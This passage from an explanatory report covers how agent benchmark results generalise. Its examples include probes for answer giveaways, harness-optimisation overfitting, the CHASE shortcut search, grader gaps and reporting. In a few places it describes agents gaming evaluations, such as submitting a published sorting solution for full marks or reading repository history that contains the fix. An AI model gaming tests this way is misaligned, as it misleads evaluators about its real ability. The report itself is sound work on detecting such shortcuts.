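*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) describes a check that the builder can adapt for tasks the agent fails. Song and Park replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. They flagged questions for human review if models still got them wrong. The builder of the invoice tasks could swap the decoys for records of unrelated suppliers. If the agent still fails, the invoice or the answer key may be at fault.

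### Patterns that a probe misses

A score at chance shows only that one probe found no clues to the answer in the part of the task it was given. Feng and colleagues made a version of SNLI by adding a code word to each sentence, so that the two words in a pair revealed the answer only when combined. A probe given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without using the meaning of either.

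They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the first model had failed. One noun should be almost useless to a person, but the word "camera", for instance, helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because people in the training examples smile at cameras.

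The invoice benchmark could have the same fault if the builder's software gave each invoice a number ending in the same digit as the right record's ID. Neither the records nor the invoice number would reveal the answer alone, but an agent that saw both could match them immediately. The builder can look for such patterns by giving the probe the five records plus one piece of the invoice that should not help, such as its number or date, and repeating this with other pieces. However, nobody can list every combination in advance.

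A different probe might also find something the first one missed. When Brown and colleagues used their language model and their random forest to choose VSI-Bench questions for removal, the two lists shared only 68 questions out of 1,132. Part of the difference may come from how they ranked the questions, but replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model also changed the ranking considerably. It is sensible to run at least two kinds of probe and treat the higher score as a minimum for what a system could learn.

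A giveaway is easier to miss in a small benchmark. If one affected 16 of the 400 invoice tasks, a probe that had learned it perfectly would score about 23%, which is within the margin of error around chance. The probe would also have had only about 13 examples to learn from. A developer who runs an agent on the public tasks thousands of times has far more opportunities to find the giveaway.

A probe also cannot show whether the distractors resemble the mistakes that clerks make, or whether the tasks resemble the fifth organisation's work. It examines the benchmark and not the agents, so finding out what a finished system has learned requires testing it on new distractors.

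## Testing whether a gain survives new tasks and new distractors

Suppose a developer tunes an agent on the public tasks of the invented invoice benchmark, and its pass rate on held-out tasks rises from 55% to 75%. The agent may have improved at checking invoices, or it may have learned something about these decoys or these four organisations that the probes missed. To find out, the developer has to test the agent on material that played no part in the tuning, and the result will depend on what is new about that material.

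### What to hold out

The builder can hold out four kinds of material, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest:

| Held out | What is new in the final test | A false rule it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Invoices and suppliers | "Invoices from this supplier go with record C" |
| Distractor recipes | The method of making the decoys | "Pick the oldest record" |
| Organisations | Policies and ways of keeping records | "Small invoices never need a second approval" |
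| Domains | The kind of work | "Every request concerns a supplier" |

A stronger test doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. If the builder adds a fifth organisation but makes its distractors with the same software as before, an agent that picks the oldest record will still pass.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers have seen. They described four levels of generality. A benchmark for one task under fixed conditions needs only new examples. If the conditions change, as when an agent books flights on a website whose layout has changed, the benchmark needs examples from the changed conditions. A benchmark for a whole domain needs new tasks, and one for agents in general needs new domains. A new distractor recipe best fits the second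 level, where the task stays the same but the conditions change.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five held out suitable test material or planned to. Those five included only one of the eight benchmarks meant to cover a whole domain. At the time, an agent called STeP led WebArena with a score of 35.8%, partly because its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on WebArena's imitation of Reddit, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this suited STeP's purpose, which was to automate tasks known in advance, but the ranking would have misled a company choosing an agent for other websites.

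Some newer benchmarks hold out more. AutomationBench makes its private tasks extra hard, which is a partial step towards a reserved recipe. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test with workplace-style tasks, separately reports results on a frozen held-out set. It also recommends labelling each submission to show whether its developers tuned it on the development tasks or had already seen the benchmark.

### What new tasks reveal

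Automatic harness optimisation, in which a program like GEPA rewrites the harness, is a good test case because the model stays the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line test. They used 45 tasks for the optimisation, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test, on which the models' pass rates were:

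| Model | Starting harness | Optimised harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice, so one attempt changes the score by about 1.5 percentage points, and none of the changes is much larger than that. Wang and colleagues infer that the optimiser had learned shortcuts for particular tasks. But even when they optimised and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average pass rate for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. Giving the original agent five attempts at each task and keeping any that passed the task's tests gave 82.0%.

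Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, had a larger gain to examine and many more test tasks. They optimised harnesses for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested them on the other 450. They compared their own optimiser with AHE, the one that Wang and colleagues had used:

| Harness | 50 tuning tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
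| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, with only a ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, with feedback from the agent about its harness | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Complete HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the tuning tasks but only 3.1 on the unseen ones. Adding the agent's feedback to HarnessCompass raised the tuning score by 4 points but lowered the score on unseen tasks by 2.6, so testing on the tuning tasks alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

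The ban on edits that mention a particular task, test or private name in the code seems to have helped a good deal. However, it would not stop an invoice agent from learning to pick the oldest record, because "pick the oldest record" mentions no task. The 450 unseen tasks come from the same set of 12 software projects as the 50, so they do not test the harness on new organisations.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, held out whole benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own harness on tasks from five benchmarks and gained an average of 5.0 points on unseen tasks from the same five. It gained 12.5 points on five benchmarks it had not used.

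Most of the larger gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness had only 49 lines of code and passed the full output of every command to the model, so a broad search could print tens of millions of characters and end the run. The new harness shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

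Shortening long outputs is a real improvement that would help in many settings. But a developer whose harness already did this would have gained far less, and Codex, a harness built by engineers, scored about the same as the evolved harness. Gains are more informative if the developer starts from a system that a buyer might otherwise use and reports the gains separately for each domain.

### Calculating the surviving gain

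New tasks cannot expose a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark, because it works on them too. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such shortcuts from task-specific ones, which fail on new questions. One task-specific shortcut is to recognise a question and open the document known to contain its answer.

Their example comes from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury Bulletins. In its documents, 95.2% of unit statements, such as "in millions of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that looked for units only there would do well on new questions about these bulletins but could fail on documents that state units in a footnote.

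To measure how much of a gain depends on such regularities, Zhu and colleagues compare the tuned and starting systems twice, before and after a change to the benchmark:

released gain = tuned score − starting score, on the benchmark as released

surviving gain = tuned score − starting score, after the change

lost gain = released gain − surviving gain

For the hypothetical invoice agent, the builder keeps the held-out invoices, policies and correct records, and replaces the decoys with ones from the reserved recipe:

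| Decoys | Starting agent | Tuned agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipes | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Reserved recipe | 52% | 57% | 5 points |

Only 5 points of the 20-point gain remain with the new decoys. The tuned agent scored 57%, while the starting agent fell 3 points, from 55% to 52%. Nobody had tuned the starting agent, so its fall shows that the new decoys are slightly harder. If the builder had not retested it, they could only have compared the tuned agent's 57% with the original 55%, and would have put the remaining gain at 2 points.

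The error can also go the other way. If the new decoys were easier, the starting agent might score 70% while the tuned agent stayed at 75%. Only 5 points of the tuned agent's gain would then remain.

Detecting a surviving gain of 5 points takes a fairly large test. Suppose that, on 100 tasks with the new decoys, the tuned agent passes 15 that the starting agent fails but fails 10 that the starting agent passes. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to 15 points. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, it runs from just above 0 to about 10 points, before allowing for differences between organisations.

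The 15 lost points may not all come from shortcuts, either. If most of the usual decoys contain a wrong digit and most of the new ones involve an outdated policy, an agent that had really learned to compare digits would still lose much of its gain. The builder could check this with another new recipe that produces wrong digits in a different way. If the gain returns, the agent has probably learned a narrow but real skill.

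### How CHASE searches for shortcuts

A reserved recipe tests only the changes that its builder thought of. Zhu and colleagues automated the search for others in a method called CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution). Each round has the following steps:

1. A coding agent called the Proposer edits the harness, using scores and run records from one set of tasks.
2. Another coding agent, the Challenger, proposes changes to the way the benchmark presents its tasks, such as its file names or the format of its search results. Its goal is to reduce the new harness's gain over the starting harness.
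3. Software checks that each change leaves the questions, answers, document contents, available tools and scoring as they were, and that the change does not depend on the question.
4. The researchers test up to two of the valid changes on a separate set of tasks.
5. They test the more damaging of the two again on tasks used in neither search. If the lost gain reaches a threshold, they add the change to an archive.
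6. In later rounds, the Proposer must find a harness that loses no more than 5 points of its gain under any archived change.

After the last round, the researchers freeze the harness and the archive, and run the final test on sealed tasks.

Step 5 needs fresh tasks because the search can choose a change that looked damaging only by luck. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, one change cut the gain by 4.4 points during the search. On fresh questions, the same change raised it by 1.6 points, so the change did not enter the archive.

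The checks do not allow the Challenger to change what documents contain. CHASE could therefore move or rename the decoys in the invoice benchmark, but not replace them with decoys from a new recipe. A new recipe tests more, but makes it harder to be sure the task still requires the same skill.

In the first round on OfficeQA, the Proposer's harness gained 8.2 points on 49 questions. The Challenger's hypothesis was that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. When software moved the text of each search result into a differently named field, the gain became a loss of 5.1 points, so the harness was sensitive to the format. But moving the units and notes as well made no further difference, so the experiment does not support the Challenger's hypothesis.

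The 5-point limit also led CHASE to reject a harness in the second round that gained 15.3 points and kept 9.2 of them after the change, because it had lost 6.1. Yet in the third round, CHASE accepted one that gained 4.1 points and kept none, because that loss was within the limit. With 49 questions and two runs of each, luck may explain much of the difference between these harnesses, but a buyer would still prefer a rule that chose the largest surviving gain.

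### What survived in the final tests

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with several other optimisers, including HarnessEvolve, which checks its edits on held-out tasks. Their gains over the starting harness on the sealed tasks, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Sealed tasks | Optimiser | Released gain | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 | HarnessEvolve | 11.70 | 3.04 |
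| Syn-Ledger | 208 | CHASE | 5.29 | 23.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | HarnessEvolve | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | CHASE | 11.43 | 10.48 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | HarnessEvolve | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | CHASE | 0.88 | 3.51 |

Syn-Ledger gives the clearest evidence because the researchers planted its shortcuts and could remove them all. Each artificial accounting task has twelve documents. Two contain the evidence, and the other ten are distractors, such as records for the wrong period or draft entries. In the released version, five features helped to identify the two documents with evidence. For example, these documents usually had shorter file names and appeared earlier in search results. None of the five features helped in the clean version.

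HarnessEvolve kept an estimated 3.04 points of its gain, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 7.7, so it may have kept none. It lost an estimated 8.65 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 14.9, which is good evidence that its improvement depended partly on the planted shortcuts.

In the clean version, the starting harness's score fell from 81.9% to 15.2%, and HarnessEvolve's fell from 93.6% to 18.3%. An agent may open files only six times and sees three of a document's six records each time, so it can't read everything. Without the starting harness for comparison, someone might have blamed tuning for HarnessEvolve's whole 75-point drop, although the untuned system dropped by 67 points.

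Such a large drop makes the gains harder to compare. A system that starts at 82% can gain at most 18 points, while one that starts at 15% can gain 85. CHASE's gain may have grown from 5.29 to 23.08 points partly because it had more room to improve. But the extra room can't explain why CHASE scored 38.3% on the clean version and HarnessEvolve only 18.3%.

The evidence from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to software projects, is much weaker. The archived change put tags around each problem description and reversed the order of the fields in the computer's responses. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from nine extra successes to four, and CHASE's from twelve to eleven. The intervals for the differences between the two optimisers' scores include zero. CHASE had also been selecting harnesses that kept their gain under this change, while HarnessEvolve's optimisation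 had not included it. The result therefore doesn't show how well CHASE's harness would handle a change that was new to both optimisers.

Zhu and colleagues tried one new change on OfficeQA, reversing the order of table columns. CHASE's gain fell from 0.88 points to zero, but the original gain was so small that it could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers also tested the OfficeQA harnesses on OfficeQA Pro V2, which has 90 questions about a separate collection of documents. HarnessEvolve had the highest score on the original sealed questions, at 69.3%, but the lowest of the five systems on Pro V2, at 24.1%. The starting harness scored 27.0% and CHASE 30.4%. CHASE led HarnessEvolve by 6.3 points (interval 0.4 to 12.6) and the starting harness by 3.3 points (interval −1.5 to 8.5). The second interval includes zero, so it remains uncertain whether CHASE's harness is better than the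 one it started from. When the researchers ran those two harnesses with a different model on FinanceBench, each scored 73.2%.

### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and colleagues prove that an archive can limit how much of a gain depends on shortcuts, including ones that nobody has identified. In the simplest case, a single archived change removes every shortcut. With probability 1 − α/2, the true lost gain is then no more than the largest loss measured on the sealed tasks plus

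√[8 ln(4a ÷ α) ÷ n]

where a is the number of versions of the benchmark in the archive, including the original, and n is the number of sealed tasks. OfficeQA had two versions and 76 sealed questions, so a 95% guarantee (α = 0.1) adds a margin of 68 percentage points. To reduce this to 5 points, the researchers would need about 14,000 questions. The formula covers the worst case, which is why the intervals from the data are so much narrower.

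The guarantee also requires that some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut. The researchers could arrange this on Syn-Ledger, but nobody can confirm it on a real benchmark. If removing every shortcut takes several changes, the limit grows with the number of changes and with any extra damage they do in combination. The proof also assumes that the sealed tasks are drawn independently from the same population as the other tasks, so it does not cover another company's invoices.

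Under another of their theorems, the search can stop when the Challenger's best change fails the confirmation test, because no other valid change can then remove much more of the gain. This holds only if the Challenger finds the most damaging change in its search tasks. In practice, it proposes a handful of changes and the researchers test at most two, so a failed search is weak evidence that no shortcut remains.

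### Telling adaptation from a shortcut

Tuning is supposed to fit an agent to its work, so losing some of the gain when the tasks or distractors change may be acceptable. Zhu and colleagues count a gain as adaptation if it relies on information the task requires, and as a shortcut if it relies on a feature of the presentation that the task does not require. A coding agent adapts when it learns how a project runs its tests, but it takes a shortcut when it reads later entries in the project's history, where the repair may already appear.

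A harness can reasonably rely on a field's name and its place in the data if the software supplier promises not to change them. The archived OfficeQA change altered both, so it may have penalised a harness for a dependence that would be harmless in a stable system.

The rule "use the newest supplier record" is wrong for invoices in general, but it may be office policy at the fictional fifth organisation, where clerks create a new record whenever a supplier changes banks. To test whether the agent is following that policy or picking the newest record regardless, the builder can change the written policy and see whether the agent's choice changes.

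Some tuning is not meant to transfer. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their harnesses while playing each of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could revise only its play. Agents were tuned and scored on the same game, so this is a fair measure of adaptation. Much the same applies to a company that tunes an agent to its own invoices, as long as it tests the agent on invoices that arrive later.

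An agent can also earn a misleading score without breaking any rules. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe an agent that was meant to discover an efficient way of sorting but submitted a published solution and received full marks. They count a score as misleading only if there is evidence that the benchmark made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file of answers but does not use it, its score does not count as misleading under this definition.

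Where possible, they also subtract the agent's score on the same task without the shortcut. This works for a single agent with no earlier version to compare it with, but only if the task is equally difficult without the shortcut. Syn-Ledger would be far from meeting that condition, given how much the untuned harness's score fell.

### How private test sets wear out

Developers can't read private tasks, but every score they receive reveals a little about those tasks. A developer can submit two versions of an agent, keep the one with the higher score, and repeat. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites Blum and Hardt's proof that a developer can overfit to a private set this way without seeing it. It also reports that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest with abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

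Luck alone could matter a lot at that scale. If 10,000 systems each had a true pass rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 69% on 100 tasks, but only about 52% on 10,000 tasks. Real submissions resemble one another, so the effect should be smaller. Bertran and colleagues also cite a result that reusing a test set does less damage when each question has many possible answers. Open-ended tasks may therefore protect a benchmark better than a choice among five supplier records.

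Detailed feedback makes a private test set unreliable sooner. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses leaderboards that score systems on several criteria and let readers weight them as they choose. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. As submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm doubles and the square root grows tenfold. The invoice builder could therefore give developers one overall score during tuning, and release scores for each recipe and organisation only after the final test.

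A second private set, used rarely, can show whether repeated use has made the first unreliable. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme to detect hidden backdoors in AI models, compares each team's results on training, test and holdout sets. If a team had learned about the test set through repeated submissions, it should have done much better on that set than on the holdout set. In the examples the report describes, teams often did better on the training set than on the other two, which indicates overfitting to the training data instead.

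A test set that has been used too often needs replacing. *ClawProBench* recommends rotating in new tasks, retiring leaked ones, and starting a new version of the leaderboard after substantial changes. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the builder should run the starting system and several older agents on both sets to avoid mistaking a difference in difficulty for a change in the agents' ability.

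Zhu and colleagues suggest publishing an archive of the changes found by CHASE with the benchmark, so that anyone can test a system under each change. As with a reserved recipe, the archive will need new entries once developers have tuned their systems to it.

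## Reporting how far a result generalises

The coverage checks, probes and reserved decoys in the invented invoice benchmark are of little use to a buyer who sees only the final score. The builder has to publish enough for her to judge whether the result is likely to hold in her own office.

### What to publish beside the score

| What to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Where the workflows came from | Whether the work resembles the reader's own |
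| The number of organisations | Whether 400 tasks represent four workplaces or forty |
| The result for each organisation | Whether the average hides a very poor result |
| The uncertainty across organisations | How far the average might be from that of similar organisations |
| How the builder made the distractors | Whether an agent could recognise them without doing the task |
| What the developers saw while tuning | Whether the final test was new to them |
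| The results with changed distractors | How much of the gain survived |

Readers also need details of the run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends naming the exact model, describing the harness, and reporting repeated trials, costs and the severity of failures. It also distinguishes between tasks an agent attempted, tasks it technically completed, tasks it completed within policy, and tasks that someone outside the system verified. For example, an invoice agent might complete a payment but break the approval policy.

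These details matter because small changes to prompts, harnesses or token budgets can reverse a result, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The paper gives the example of a token limit that stops an agent early in a test of cyberattacks. The score is wrong if it is meant to measure the agent's general ability. If it is meant to measure the agent under that limit, the score is right but may not apply to anyone with a larger budget. Readers need to know both the limit and what the score is meant to measure to tell which problem applies.

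Current reporting falls well short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the median benchmark, the available documentation filled 10.7% of the fields in their reporting scheme. Software gathered most of this information, so some of the missing details may exist in places it did not search. But where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases, so missing settings are a practical problem.

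### How 445 benchmark papers handled validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark builders justify their conclusions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts read these papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

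| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

In 12.3% of the papers, the builders relied entirely on tasks that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it does with larger numbers. Using procedures only from organisations willing to share them carries the same risk.

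Few of the papers checked their results against practice. The review reports that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these seem to have been counted because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. The detailed coding lists only 23 comparisons with results from a more realistic setting.

By the reviewers' standard, papers rarely overclaimed. The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition 435 times and inconsistent 18 times. Weak evidence was a more common problem. A paper can keep to its definition and still give little reason to believe that its tasks represent what it defined.

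These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it misses most workflow benchmarks and anything a company published on its own website.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings. Several items bear directly on generalisation:

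- State the scope of what the benchmark covers and acknowledge what it excludes.
- Choose tasks so that they represent the whole range of the work.
- Keep some tasks held out.
- Report the sample size, and the uncertainty of every main score.
- Check whether failures come from something other than the intended skill.
- Explain how the benchmark relates to real applications, and discuss its limitations.

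They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. This would clearly improve most benchmarks, but the builder of a workflow benchmark could complete the checklist and still mislead a buyer. For example, an interval of 50% to 60% that treats all 400 invoice tasks as independent would satisfy the item on uncertainty. The checklist also has no item on how the builder made the distractors.

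### Separating the work from what the grader checks

A score can also mislead if the grader checks less than the task requires. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record with four fields to make this visible. For the invoice benchmark it might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Invoice benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Checking an invoice against records and rules |
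| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | A clerk's role, with one invoice, five supplier records and a payment policy |
| Required work product | What the work must leave for the next person or system | An approval against the right record, or a withheld payment, with any note the policy requires |
| Evaluated result | The part of that product the grader checks | Which record the agent used |

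Hua and colleagues tried the record on APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, an agent must write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original file. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. With one added check, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

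They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the benchmark's Integration section, which involves connecting business and cloud services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that should match the source data. In 10 they checked some of it, and in three they checked none. An agent could therefore change some of the data and still pass 13 of the 25 tasks. In one of these, a script that uploads an empty table, without reading the support tickets it should archive, passes all 14 tests.

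The audit is fairly reliable as a description of the tests. Two researchers coded the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25. A third later agreed with every final decision, but only after the team had clarified its definitions using the same tasks. The team ran faulty scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the rest from the test code. It also did not measure how often agents submit altered data, so the audit can't be used to correct APEX-SWE scores.

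Hua and colleagues classify requirements that a grader doesn't check by where they come from. If the task materials or the benchmark's own claim state the requirement, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the builder should add the check or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, the omission marks a scope boundary rather than a fault. The score is still valid for what the benchmark claims, but it doesn't measure the work beyond that boundary.

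One task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The model must create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In practice someone would have to sign off and archive such a tool, but neither the task nor the benchmark's claim includes this, so it is a scope boundary. The task does require the tool to cover every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide has no check for this, which is an evaluation gap. AutomationBench's meeting task also has an evaluation gap, because the agent must state which meeting took priority and none of the published checks cover the answer.

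Broader claims create more gaps under this rule, which gives builders a good reason to claim less. But the rule applies to requirements within a task, so it can't reveal missing kinds of task, such as invoices from suppliers that have changed banks. Hua and colleagues also leave sample size out of their record, so builders need to report the coverage figures and the results for each organisation alongside it. Nobody has yet tested whether builders who use the record make better benchmarks.

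### A misleading sentence and a complete statement

Suppose the developer of the invented invoice agent announces:

> Our agent approves 75% of company invoices correctly, up from 55% before tuning.

Both numbers come from the benchmark. The builder's complete statement might read as follows, treating the figures from the earlier examples as results for a single agent:

> This benchmark tests whether an agent chooses the right supplier record for an invoice. It has 400 tasks, 100 from each of four organisations in one country. We want it to represent invoices at companies with 50 to 500 employees across the European Union. Invoices with a purchase order make up 80% of the tasks but about 50% of that population. No task involves a supplier that has changed banks, though about 10% of real invoices do. The developer tuned the agent on 300 public tasks and tried 20 versions. On the other 100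 tasks, which the developer had not seen, the tuned agent passed 75% and the untuned agent 55%. We made the decoys in both sets by altering supplier records, taking duplicates from real files and writing outdated payment policies. When we replaced the decoys in those 100 tasks with mistakes that payment clerks remembered making, the tuned agent passed 57% and the untuned agent 52%. The 95% interval for this 5-point gain runs from −5 to 15 points, before allowing for differences between organisations. The developer also tuned the agent on three organisations at a time and tested it on the fourth, with the original decoys. It passed 66%, 55%, 74% and 45%, an average of 60%, while the untuned agent passed 62%, 48%, 71% and 39%. At another similar organisation, the tuned agent might score anywhere from about 15% to 100%. The grader checks only which record the agent used, not the agent's reasons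 or the cost of its mistakes.

The range from 15% to 100% comes from the same prediction formula as before, applied to the four scores from organisations left out of the tuning. With the complete statement, a reader can check each sentence that someone might write about the agent:

| Sentence | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|
| "The tuned agent passed 75% of the held-out tasks." | Yes. It describes what happened in the test. |
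| "The agent approves 75% of company invoices correctly." | No. The tasks have a different mix of invoices from the population and leave out one kind entirely. |
| "Tuning made the agent 20 points better at choosing supplier records." | Only with the usual decoys. With new ones the gain was 5 points, and may have been zero. |
| "Tuning also helps at organisations the developer did not tune on." | Probably, by 2 to 8 points on average, if they resemble these four and the decoys are of the usual kinds. |
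| "A fifth organisation can expect about 60%." | No. This is an average, and four organisations are too few to predict another. |
| "The agent copes with suppliers that have changed banks." | There is no evidence either way. |
| "The agent can pay invoices without review." | No. The test ends before payment and counts every mistake equally. |

The announcement wrongly replaces "held-out tasks" with "company invoices", which turns a measurement into a prediction about thousands of untested companies.

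### When a result feeds a deployment or safety decision

A company deciding whether to use an agent needs evidence about the whole arrangement in which it will work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this argument about alignment, which is roughly how well a system's behaviour fits what people intend and need. They write behaviour as

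B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is what surrounds it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and the oversight. A test of the model alone can't determine B unless S and C stay fixed. For example, two clinics could use the same model to answer a question about drug interactions. In one it answers immediately, while in the other the software makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first.

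One study tested three models with four sets of instructions, collecting 180 transcripts. Two raters scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. Instructions to state uncertainties, assumptions and ways to verify the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with the same instructions. Each average comes from only 12 transcripts and no real users took part, but the change in Claude's average is too large to be luck. A buyer therefore can't assume a harness that improved one model will improve another.

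Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row template whose last row gives the scope of the claim, meaning the combinations of model, harness and context that the evidence covers. Rows can be marked "not measured". They also say that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of a model's responses, gives only an upper bound for claims about deployment. This can't be literally true of performance, because their own experiment shows that better instructions can raise a model's score. It's safer to say that deployed performance could be higher or lower than such evidence suggests.

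A 57% pass rate might be good enough for the invoice agent if a clerk checks every suggestion, but letting the agent pay suppliers unattended might be reckless. The decision also depends on rare, serious mistakes, which can't be seen in an average pass rate. Suppose the agent makes no payments to a wrong account in 100 independent tests. The true rate of such payments could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an office that handles 1,000 invoices a month would make about 30 of these payments each month. The office would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

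When testers are assessing whether a model is too dangerous to release, a score that is too low may be a worse error than one that is too high. For example, a token limit that stops an agent halfway through a cyberattack makes the model look safer than it is. A report that supports a safety decision should therefore state both the model's score and how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from it.

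### Testing at the adopting organisation

The fifth organisation could learn more from 200 of its own invoices than from all 400 benchmark tasks. If it picks them at random from recent work, the margin of error on the agent's pass rate will be at most about 7 points either way, because the result doesn't have to generalise from other organisations. Even 50 invoices would give a margin of about 14 points, far narrower than a range from 15% to 100%. The benchmark is still useful for deciding which agents are worth trying.

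A random sample will contain few of the invoices that matter most. If 10% of invoices come from suppliers that have changed banks, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 such invoices. An agent could handle all 20 correctly and still have a true failure rate of up to 14% on these cases. The organisation should test extra invoices from such suppliers and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall score.

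The test should use the same model, harness, permissions and payment policy as the real work. The agent should recommend payments without making them, while clerks continue as usual. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a second clerk can decide who was right, because past decisions contain mistakes too. The organisation should decide beforehand which mistakes would rule the agent out. If it changes the harness after seeing the results, it will need new invoices for the final test.

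Published guidance supports such local tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft for public comment, describes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's goals. In *DICE* (Shrivastava and Aoyagui, 2025), the adopting organisation defines some of the qualities to test. A psychiatrist who wants a model to help with preliminary assessments might test whether it discourages self-harm and whether it agrees too readily with patients. An accounts department might test whether the agent withholds payment when no record matches.

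Not every office has the time or expertise to do this well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations with such constraints, but cannot meet every evaluation objective. A small office could start with 50 invoices and still have a clerk approve every payment until it has more evidence.

Testing also has to continue after adoption, because suppliers, policies and models change. NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems in use, including field studies and incident tracking. For invoices, a clerk could recheck a random sample every month and repeat the original test whenever the developer updates the model.

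### Disclosure, secrecy and unread caveats

One objection to full reporting is that describing the distractors helps developers tune to them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators keep the contents of sensitive datasets private but explain how they made and validated them. This protects individual answers, but developers could still use an explanation of how the distractors were made to tune to them.

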